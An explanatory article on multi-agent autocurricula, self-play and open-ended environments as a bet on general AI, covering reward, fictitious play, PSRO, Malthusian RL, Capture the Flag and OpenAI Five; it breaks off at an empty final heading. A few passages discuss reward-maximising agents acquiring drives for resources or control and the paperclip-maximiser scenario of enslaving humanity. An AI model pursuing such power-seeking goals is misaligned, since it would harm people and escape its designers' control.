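# Multi-agent autocurricula and open-ended environments as a planned route to general AI

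## Reinforcement learning, self-play and the bet on rich environments

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another by adapting to each other. Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere trained such agents in board games, video games and simulated physical worlds. Some of them bet that competition and open-ended simulated worlds, with enough computing power, would produce generally intelligent agents. An open-ended process keeps producing new, learnable challenges instead of reaching a final solution. This approach relies on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

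### Learning from reward

Suppose a program has to steer a small cleaning robot through a simulated flat and back to its charging dock. The program is the agent. The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes in training, including the walls, the furniture, the dock and the rules that determine what happens when the robot drives into a chair. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the decision-making part, so under that definition the robot's wheels and sensors also belong to the environment.

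At each step the agent receives an observation (the sensor readings) and picks an action (forward, left, right). The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. An episode is one run, from a starting position until the robot docks or the time runs out.

The agent chooses its actions by means of a policy, the learned function that turns what it has observed into its next action. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it more exactly as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. An untrained policy drives the robot about at random. Training adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions which tend to lead to reward become more probable. The quantity to maximise is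 the expected value of the return, which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, write as

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With their value of 0.995, reaching the dock after 100 steps is worth about 0.61 and reaching it after 200 steps about 0.37, so the shorter route wins.

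If the dock is several rooms away, random driving almost never reaches it, so nearly every episode scores 0 and gives the agent nothing to learn from. A designer can get round this by starting the robot right beside the dock and moving the start further back as the policy improves. Each starting position, together with the way of scoring the run, is a task, and a sequence of tasks that someone has arranged to direct learning is a curriculum. The finished policy may not be useful in a different flat or for fetching a ball. Using what an agent learned in one task on a different task is called transfer.

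### Opponents of the right strength

In the robot's case, a person has to judge how fast to move the start back. In a two-player game, the designer can hand much of that job to self-play, training an agent against current or past copies of itself. A beginner who plays only world champions loses every game, so the results don't show which of its moves were better. A champion who plays only beginners learns as little. Against a copy of itself, the agent wins about as often as it loses, small differences in play decide the outcome, and the opponent improves as the agent does. Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI called this "a perfect curriculum". Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind described the resulting partner as "neither too strong nor too weak" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), and added that an agent which learns to exploit its own errors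 forces itself to correct them.

Both groups cite TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, as a precursor. It learned backgammon by self-play and was the first program to play the game competitively with human experts. DeepMind's AlphaZero later applied self-play to Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero learns to estimate which moves are promising in a position and who is likely to win. It then searches through possible continuations to choose better moves than the estimates alone would suggest. It plays against itself using this search, and the games become training data for improving the estimates. The only reward comes at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

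That one signal produced a good deal of recognisable Go knowledge. Leibo and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of human Go experts, and later dropped some of them for new variations. Silver and colleagues write that earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to fit the pieces together. AlphaZero, by contrast, had one objective, and its abilities came already integrated. The training method carried over from Go to chess, but AlphaZero had to learn new abilities for chess.

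Self-play needed more help outside board games. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to wrestle and to defend a goal. A humanoid that cannot stand will not win a bout by luck, so they rewarded basics such as standing and moving forward during the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, gradually phasing this reward out in favour of the reward for winning. They also found that when agents trained only against the latest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against random older versions of the opponent worked much better.

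### The problem problem

Self-play mattered beyond games because it seemed to remove an obstacle that Leibo and colleagues named the "problem problem", the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments for agents to adapt to. They introduce it with a solitaire game in which one player places black stones on an empty 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who has found it has nothing further to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's expansion, Black has to respond, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The added difficulty comes from the other player, since the board is the same size and the aim has hardly changed.

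Leibo and colleagues thought much of their own field was training agents in isolation. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments, so an agent learning alone can become only as intelligent as its environments require. DeepMind and others had built three-dimensional worlds in which single agents learned to navigate mazes, forage and pass memory tests. Going further by that route requires people to keep building worlds, which Leibo and colleagues compare to the labour of designing video games. A separate, later worry is that environments capable of producing intelligence may be rare. They propose that nature avoided the labour of building worlds because each species is part of the environment of the others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which allowed organisms that depend on it to evolve. Leibo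 and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for challenges that arise in this way, from cooperation as well as from rivalry.

### Four claims in one bet

The hope that such a process would end in general intelligence combines four claims:

1. Competition among learning agents generates an endless supply of new problems.
2. In a rich enough world, the skills that agents acquire by solving those problems are general.
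3. Standard learning algorithms with enough computing power suffice.
4. The agents that result pursue goals of their own.

A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others. Go comes close to supplying endless problems, but playing it will not teach a program to drive a robot to its dock, however long the program trains. Someone might also agree that rich worlds produce general skills but think that nobody has yet invented an algorithm that can learn in them.

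The OpenAI researchers who worked on hide-and-seek, a simulated game with movable boxes and ramps, committed most fully to the first three claims. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) wrote that autocurricula in physically grounded, open-ended environments could eventually let agents acquire "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills", and they credited their results to "standard reinforcement learning algorithms at scale". They also said that the strategies available in their game were limited and that the results were a proof of concept.

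Leibo and colleagues called their paper a manifesto in its subtitle, but they were less sure about autocurricula than the people who later adopted the term. They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity to solve the "problem problem", and answer, "Perhaps not." Competing agents can repeatedly learn and unlearn the same tricks. Other animals also compete, but their innovations have not accumulated as human ones have. Leibo and colleagues argue that competition must be combined with a long cultural memory, which lets one innovation build on another. This is a considerable amendment, since it makes competition only one part of what is needed.

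The claim about algorithms and computing power grew out of work on Dota 2, a team video game in which a match involves about 20,000 decisions. Most researchers had expected games that long to require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into shorter ones. When OpenAI presented its Dota system in 2018, it wrote that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". After the system beat the world champions in 2019, OpenAI reported that the fundamental improvement it had needed was scale. It also conceded that the method needs so much experience that it can be impractical outside a simulation.

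Researchers can build game-playing agents without accepting the whole bet that self-play in rich environments will lead to general AI. In his speech *OpenAI Five intro*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gave a modest reason for choosing Dota, calling it "a great training ground for AI". Berner and colleagues conclude in the full technical account that self-play can reach superhuman performance on a difficult task, but they do not conclude that the system was generally intelligent. They also describe the help it had, including hand-written rules for buying items and extra rewards for actions such as collecting resources. The results of TD-Gammon and AlphaZero likewise support a claim about mastering games.

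Baker and colleagues wrote about skills and Leibo and colleagues about innovations, but neither group predicted that its agents would acquire drives, meaning dispositions to pursue something, such as resources or control, that persist across situations. The closest Leibo and colleagues come is citing a theory that human intelligence evolved largely through the need to manipulate others and climb a dominance hierarchy. If competition did produce human intelligence in that way, it is fair to ask what besides intelligence it would produce in machines.

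### "Reward is enough" and its critics

*Reward is enough*, by four researchers then at DeepMind, is the best-known general defence of intelligence through reward. It contains a hypothesis and a conjecture. The hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still needs perception to recognise good nuts, memory to find where it buried them, and social intelligence to mislead its rivals about the place. The conjecture is that powerful reinforcement learning agents placed in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence.

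Silver and colleagues also argue against training only on recorded behaviour. A large data set of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester, but an agent that acts for itself can find solutions nobody has recorded.

The paper strongly claims that rich worlds produce general abilities, but it commits to little else in the bet. It treats other agents as part of the environment and lists multi-agent set-ups among the variations on the standard problem. It argues that intelligence in some form should emerge whatever the specifics of the environment. It also says that a good agent may need "as-yet-undiscovered" algorithms, and it offers no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need.

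Co-authors David Silver and Richard Sutton have since diverged on simulation. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). He raised $1.1 billion and takes AlphaZero's self-play as his main model, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab on the "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. Sutton believes in learning from experience no less than Silver does, but that belief gives him no reason to expect a simulator to be rich enough.

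TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that its defenders repeat it where they should offer specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) denies that reward maximisation explains the abilities on the list at all. The vagueness charge has some force against the hypothesis, since almost any behaviour looks like reward maximisation if one may choose the reward afterwards. It has less force against the conjecture, which would fail if someone built the rich environment, trained a powerful agent in it and found that the agent's abilities were narrow.

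Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the use of reward but object to reducing it to a single number. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Suppose three policies for a delivery robot score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, the balanced policy always totals 4, while the better of the two extreme policies totals at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced policy, even if everybody wants it. This argument is sound against weighted sums but not against every single-number reward, because a designer could set the reward at the end of each episode to the lower of the two scores, and (4, 4) would then win. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent trained on only one number has no basis for adjusting when people's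 priorities change, and this objection still applies to the redesigned reward.

Silver and colleagues argue that almost any reward would do, and give the example of an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues object on safety grounds that this example closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource.

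Even so, the pebble collector has only one goal, which its designers chose, and any influence it gains over people is a means to collecting pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues describe a precedent in evolution for agents that develop goals of their own. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet the animals it produced do not necessarily have reproduction as a goal. They pursue food, company and relief from pain because those pursuits tended to lead to offspring in their ancestors' environments. Vamplew and colleagues think it conceivable that artificial agents could also construct internal rewards of this kind. If so, such an agent's goals would depend on its environment as well as on the reward its designers specified. In a multi-agent environment, they would also depend on which behaviours the other agents made advantageous.

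## How competing agents create a curriculum for each other

Which behaviour pays off in a multi-agent environment changes whenever one of the agents learns something. Take a simulated striker and goalkeeper, each with a body that it must learn to control. The striker earns +1 for a goal and −1 for a save, and the keeper earns the reverse. Their training might go like this:

1. Some of the striker's early kicks happen to go to the right and score, so training makes kicks to the right more probable.
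2. The keeper's best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against the opponent's present behaviour, is now to cover the right. While the kicks went anywhere, neither side was better than the other.
3. The keeper learns to dive right, which takes many episodes because a dive is a long series of joint movements.
4. Kicks to the right stop scoring. The striker's best response is now to kick left, so it has to learn a new movement, and once it has done so the keeper's problem changes again.

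Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. Nobody plans the resulting autocurriculum, since each agent only follows its own reward.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

In a textbook penalty game, kicking left is a single action, but a reinforcement learning agent with a simulated body can only make small joint movements. Leibo and colleagues therefore separate the strategic choice (kick left) from the implementation policy, which combines elementary actions to carry it out. Each player has only two strategies, but learning to carry them out well can occupy both agents for a long time. Each strategic shift can also free a learner from a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve even though much better policies exist.

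An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so designers normally make it act at random now and then or reward it for reaching unfamiliar situations. In an autocurriculum, the opponent drives exploration instead. When a goalkeeper learns to block a striker's usual shot, that shot earns less reward, and the striker finds new behaviour just by following its reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It works only if some small change to the current policy earns more reward, which is why Bansal and colleagues had to reward their humanoids for standing before the humanoids could learn to wrestle.

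Biologists call the same process an evolutionary arms race. Faster predators select for faster prey, which in turn select for faster predators. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the related Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that organisms must keep evolving merely to maintain their fitness relative to others. This makes progress hard for engineers to measure. Two evenly matched agents each win about half their games whether both are improving or both are cycling through the same strategies, so engineers must test them against outside opponents to find out which is happening.

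### Challenges from rivals and from within a group

The striker and the keeper pose exogenous challenges to each other, meaning challenges from competition between units at the same level. A unit is anything that adapts, such as a learning agent, a species or a society. Most units consist of smaller ones that also adapt, and an endogenous challenge arises when those smaller units compete or fail to coordinate. In cancer, for example, some of the body's cells go back to multiplying for their own benefit.

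In societies, endogenous challenges often take the form of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 3 units of damage to the grazing, which the ten bear equally. The owner gains 0.7 and the group as a whole loses 2. All the herders have the same incentive, so they all add cows, and one who holds back alone does little to protect the grass. An institution, which is a system of rules, norms or beliefs, can change the incentive for everyone at once. For example, a fine of 1 per extra cow turns the owner's gain of 0.7 into a loss of 0.3.

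Someone then has to count the cows and collect the fines. That takes effort, and all ten herders enjoy the recovered pasture whether or not they helped, so each would rather leave the policing to the others. This is the second-order free-rider problem. The herders could hire a watchman, but then someone has to monitor him. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma always creates another, so cooperation generates an autocurriculum. They see a hint of the first step in this sequence in an experiment by Edward Hughes and others, where some learning agents came to punish those who over-exploited a shared resource.

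The claim that the series never ends is much stronger. Other researchers have modelled ways it could end, for instance by letting a bad reputation in one matter hurt a person in others. Leibo and colleagues reply that this gives people a reason to fake their reputations. They concede that easy monitoring can explain some cooperation, and they list how to state their claim formally as an open question. They also expect the two kinds of challenge to interact, since an ant colony that suppresses conflict among its members does better against rival colonies.

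### Where the loop breaks

The next challenge may not be a new one. Once the striker has switched to the left and the keeper has followed, the right is open again. Rock-paper-scissors can produce the same kind of cycle with three strategies. Suppose each new policy is the best response to the latest one alone. If the first policy plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. The fourth is therefore no better than the first, even though each policy beats the one before it.

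Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the trouble to an assumption behind self-play, that a policy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds if the game is transitive, which means that every agent has a rating $f$ such that

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

where $\phi(v,w)$ is positive if agent $v$ beats agent $w$. In a purely cyclic game, by contrast, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents, so no agent is better than another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game, one in which the players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Cycles are common where players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker. Even Go is not free of them: Leibo and colleagues cite work by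 Karl Tuyls and others that found such cycles among versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen.

Forgetting can cause a loop even if the game does not force one. A network that trains only against its newest opponent may forget how to beat an older one, and then a strategy that every agent abandoned long ago works again. Some forgetting is harmless, however. The chess openings that AlphaZero played most often changed during training, presumably because it found better ones.

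The loop can also stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone and so none has a reason to pose the others a new problem. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose each move at random with equal probability. Leibo and colleagues expect games with few strategies to end this way, whereas self-play in Go and chess seems able to keep producing new ideas. Equilibrium is a good result for someone building a poker program, but for the plan to reach general intelligence through competition, it means the supply of new problems has run out. Most fixes for cycling aim to reach such an equilibrium.

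### Training against the whole history

The oldest repair is to respond to everything the opponent has played so far. Suppose the history contains 10 rock, 5 paper and 2 scissors. The average payoffs against it are:

- rock: $(2-5)/17 = -3/17$
- paper: $(10-2)/17 = +8/17$
- scissors: $(5-10)/17 = -5/17$

In rock-paper-scissors, if each new policy is added to the history, paper stays the best response for 14 rounds, then scissors is best for 27. The best response still rotates, but after those 41 rounds the most that any move can earn against the history has fallen from 8/17 (about 0.47) to 10/58 (about 0.17). The mix of moves in the history slowly approaches one third each.

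G. W. Brown introduced this procedure, fictitious play, in 1951. In two-player zero-sum games the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Fictitious self-play adapts the procedure to games with many steps, and the agents learn an approximate best response from experience instead of computing an exact one. In the version that Heinrich and Silver (2016) built with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, each agent goes through these steps:

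1. It plays against the other agents and stores the results in one memory. A separate memory holds the actions it took when playing its own best response.
2. From the stored results, one network learns by reinforcement an approximate best response to the other agents' average behaviour.
3. From the stored actions, another network learns to imitate the agent's own average behaviour.
4. In the next games the agent mostly plays its average strategy and occasionally its best response, which supplies fresh data for both memories.

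Heinrich and Silver tested this on Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. They measured exploitability, the amount that a perfect opponent would win on average, which is zero at equilibrium. Their method reduced it to 0.06, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. When the agents stored only a sliding window of their recent behaviour, their method diverged too.

A simpler variant stores old copies of the policy and picks opponents from them at random. The $i$-th policy plays each of its predecessors with probability $1/(i-1)$, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, later used a more selective version of this method.

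In a recent experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a language model writes and mutates small programs for Core War, a game in which programs share one computer memory and win by making each other crash. Each round of this arms race evolves a new program to defeat all previous champions. Programs from a single round were narrow specialists. Together they beat or matched 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent. With more rounds the programs became more general, even against human-written programs not used in training.

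However, independent runs also came to behave alike, and the challenge changed less from round to round. With 100 champions in the history, a new one is only one opponent among 101. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that new champions have less influence as the history grows. The long history protects against cycling, but it also slows the supply of new challenges that this route to general AI depends on.

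### Choosing opponents with a payoff table

Drawing equally from the whole history also wastes many games on weak early policies. Policy Space Response Oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose how to weight them:

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
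3. Compute a meta-strategy from the table, meaning a set of probabilities with which each player uses its stored policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
5. Add the new policies to the store and return to step 2.

If the meta-strategy puts all its weight on the newest policy, the method is the rotating procedure from rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and using the Nash equilibrium of the table gives an older algorithm called double oracle. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper, then scissors, and stops when the equilibrium puts one third on each. It has to collect every strategy in the game before it stops, which would be impractical in a large game with the same structure. The table also grows quickly. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000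 for five.

The method also made agents less dependent on the partner they had trained with. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a grid world, then matched agents from separate training runs. These new pairs earned 34.2 per cent less than agents that had trained together on a small map, and 71.7 per cent less on the largest map. With a faster approximation of the method, the losses fell to 5.5 and 15.0 per cent. There was no such gap in an apple-collecting game that required little coordination.

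Responding to the equilibrium can end learning too early. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game that contains many versions of rock, paper and scissors, some of which win more reliably than others. Once the store holds one weak trio, an even mixture of the three is an equilibrium of the whole game. No new policy can beat it, so the algorithm stops without finding the stronger versions. They instead train each policy in the equilibrium only against the opponents it beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths. This worked better than the other methods in two games about dividing limited resources, though they warn that it can produce specialists whose tricks work against a single opponent.

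*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) has since cast doubt on how much of this complexity is necessary. In 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, neither neural fictitious self-play nor Policy Space Response Oracles outperformed policy gradient methods, the standard algorithms that directly make rewarded actions more probable. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned these methods badly, in particular by giving them too little incentive to keep their choices random. The result supports the bet's claim that standard algorithms suffice. But it concerns exploitability in two-player games small enough to compute it exactly, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods keeps generating new skills.

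### Letting populations grow

Malthusian reinforcement learning changes the number of agents as well as their policies. It takes its name from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to population growth. In the algorithm, success attracts more agents, crowding eats up the gains, and the agents must find something new to keep their reward. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, implement it as follows:

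1. Divide the agents into species, each with one shared policy network, and create several copies of the environment, called islands.
2. Distribute the members of each species over the islands at random, with a probability for each island.
3. Run an episode on every island, and train each species' network on the experience of all its members.
4. Raise the probability of the islands where the species earned most, but keep some members on the poorer ones. The total number of agents stays constant, so an island gains agents only if others lose them.

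Researchers tested whether crowding helps agents explore, using a game called Clamity in which young clams can swim about or settle permanently and filter food. Settling at once gives a steady income, and settling beside a nutrient patch more than ten steps away gives a larger one. A lone learner loses income with every step it swims, so it learns to settle immediately. Even a bonus for curiosity did not make it find the patches consistently. In a crowd, clams stop filtering food when their shells touch, so they swim apart and some reach a patch. These agents still swam to the patches when the researchers later tested them alone.

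Agents from a fixed population of 32 also found the patches, but apparently less consistently, and they later went back to settling immediately. Clamity is a clear case of exploration by exploitation, with crowding rather than an opponent driving agents to explore. It is weaker evidence that competition creates problems for agents to solve, because the researchers designed the patches and the penalty for crowding.

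Another game rewarded agents for specialising in one of two shrubs that suppress each other's growth. Populations of four species earned more reward than a population of one species, whose single network had to learn both specialities and when to use each. However, the method does not guarantee that cycling will be avoided, and population sizes can oscillate endlessly, according to the paper.

### Whether innovations accumulate

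Agents can avoid cycles without building on earlier innovations. If old opponents are stored, a new policy must still do well against them, but it may have to learn basic behaviour from scratch, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge. Kumar and colleagues' method can start each round from the earlier champions, a simple form of inheritance.

Leibo and colleagues also had doubts about accumulation in their own proposal, so they added a long cultural memory to it. They picture competition and memory in a loop. A growing population competes for the same resources, and the pressure leads somebody to invent a better technique. Other people copy it accurately, more of them survive, and the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a craft when one master dies. The loop continues until the environment can support no more people and no further invention can raise that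 limit. They also propose a self-domestication loop, in which groups gradually weed out aggressive members.

Malthusian reinforcement learning reproduces the part of this loop in which success leads to crowding, which leads to invention. Members of a species share a network, so they share everything they learn, but one species cannot copy another's discovery. The paper introducing the method expresses hope that later work will combine population growth with imitation, and the manifesto lists how to build a cumulative-culture loop in software among its unanswered questions.

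## Self-play at scale in Capture the Flag and Dota 2

Leduc poker and Clamity are small enough for researchers to check what each agent gains from its rivals. By 2018, DeepMind was training competing agents in Quake III Arena and OpenAI was doing the same in Dota 2. Both are commercial video games with professional players. Both labs used team play, so their agents had to cooperate as well as compete.

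### Thirty agents and a scoreboard

DeepMind chose Capture the Flag, a Quake mode in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. A player scores by touching the opposing team's flag and carrying it home, but only if their own team's flag is still there. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw a low-resolution version of a human player's screen. It chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging fifteen times a second, which came to 4,500 choices before it got the result of a game.

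The result of a game gives an agent very little to learn from. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues found that self-play agents learned nothing when winning was the only source of reward. Other agents also earned points for useful events, using Quake's own scale, such as 6 for capturing the flag and 1 for picking it up. These agents improved but levelled off below strong human players.

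The researchers then let the rewards themselves evolve. Their method has two levels of learning, which in simplified form maximise

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

where $\rho_t$ is the scoreboard event at step $t$ and $w(\rho_t)$ is the reward that this particular agent receives for it. Each agent has its own table $w$ of 13 numbers, one for each kind of event. On the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to collect as much of this internal reward as possible. On the outer level, population-based training adjusts the tables, along with settings such as the learning rate, to raise the chance of winning. If an agent's table pays too much for tagging, the agent may chase opponents and ignore the flag. It will then lose, and its table will probably die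 out.

Training goes through these steps, with many games running at once:

1. The training program picks one agent at random from a population of 30, adds three more of similar skill, and divides the four at random into two teams.
2. They play a game on a randomly chosen map.
3. Each agent updates its own policy from its own experience and its own internal reward.
4. The result changes the agents' Elo ratings. These come from chess and predict the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings.
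5. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another one. If the agent's predicted chance of winning is below a threshold, it copies the other's policy, reward table and settings. Each copied number then has a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth, and the agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

For the matchmaking in the first step, the program gives each candidate a weight proportional to

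$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

where $p$ is the first agent's chance of beating the candidate. A candidate that it beats five times in six is about seven times less likely to get into the game than an equal. The ratings keep opponents evenly matched, as copies do in self-play, and the agents also meet a variety of styles.

The reward tables changed a good deal over training. Early on, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base. Something similar happens on a larger scale in evolution, where selection for one outcome produces animals that pursue other things. But the process had little freedom, because the designers chose the 13 events and whether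 each began as a reward or a penalty, and changing a value by a fifth cannot turn a reward into a penalty or a penalty into a reward.

The maps also came from the designers. For indoor games, a program placed rooms of random size and joined them with maze corridors. It made the two halves match so that neither team had an advantage, then rotated the map at random so that agents couldn't navigate by the sky. Outdoor games used 1,000 hilly landscapes, ten of which the researchers reserved for testing. Competing agents can create new tactical problems for each other but not new maps, so this part of the curriculum still depended on people.

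### How the agents did against people

Jaderberg and colleagues called their system the FTW agent, short for "For The Win". By the end of training, each agent had played about 450,000 games, which would take a person more than four years of continuous play. The researchers invited 40 people with experience of first-person games to five tournaments on maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen. The participants didn't know whether their teammates and opponents were human. A pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as their partner, and these mixed teams won just 5 per cent of the time.

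Some of this advantage came from speed and accuracy. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for the humans, and hit with 80 per cent of their tags, against 48. Humans had a sharper picture and finer controls, and made a much larger share of their tags at long range. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than people did. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a post accompanying their *Science* paper, adds that agents trained with human-like reaction times also performed well. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the best humans won about 21 per cent of games when the agents had a quarter-second delay.

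In a separate experiment in the preprint, two professional games testers teamed up against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map and found a weakness. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and talked constantly so that they could carry the flag another way. After six hours they were winning consistently. The agents were no longer learning, so they could not change their routes in response. When the map changed every game, the testers found no reliable strategy and won only 25 per cent of games, with 6.3 per cent drawn.

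### One Dota agent, trained for ten months

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, earns gold by killing enemies and small computer-controlled creatures, and spends the gold on items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the main building in the other's base.

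OpenAI Five controlled a team with five copies of a single neural network of about 159 million parameters. Each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, such as the positions and health of visible units, instead of the picture on the screen. Its training, as Berner and colleagues describe it, was a continuous loop:

1. Tens of thousands of processors run games. In 80 per cent of them the latest policy plays itself, and in the other 20 per cent it plays an older version.
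2. After every 256 decisions, or about half a minute of play, the machines send what happened to a central group of graphics processors.
3. Those processors adjust the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy gradient method. Each adjustment uses between one and three million time steps of experience.
4. After 32 adjustments they publish a new version, which the running games pick up without waiting for the match to end.

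The short segments in the second step mattered more than the team expected. At first, the machines sent only complete games, so the experience was hours old and came from a policy thousands of adjustments behind the current one, which often made it useless or harmful. Training on each piece of experience an average of two or three times halved the speed of early learning, and training on it about eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. The method therefore needed an enormous number of games, and by April 2019 the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

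The older opponents were there to prevent forgetting. The program gave each old version $i$ a score $q_i$ and chose it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current agent beat version $i$, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of old versions and $\eta$ is a small constant, 0.01. When the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that some versions play less often, so a score's average rate of fall depends only on how often that version loses. Versions that still cause trouble therefore keep returning. This is simpler than calculating an equilibrium from a payoff table, and less wasteful than drawing equally from the whole history.

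Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. In that time Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions of Dota, and the OpenAI team kept adding heroes, items and observations. Starting again each time would have been too slow, so the team used a set of techniques they called surgery to fit the existing agent to the new conditions. Suppose that part of the network calculates $y = Wx$ and the designers want to add some new observations $x'$. They extend the matrix $W$ with zeros:

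$$\hat{y} = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The enlarged network plays exactly as before, and further training can replace the zeros with useful values. The team performed more than twenty such operations, including one that raised the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million.

Adjusting the agent's policy had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computing by the match against the world champions. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second, sustained for a day. Adjusting the policy accounted for only about 30 per cent of the cost, and most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the agent's moves.

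Afterwards, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final conditions. In two months and with 150±5 petaflop/s-days, it learned to beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. Surgery had kept a strong agent available through ten months of changes, but that agent ended up less skilled than it could have been. Rerun needed much less compute because the team already had the finished environment and had learned from the first run which settings worked.

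### What the reward paid for

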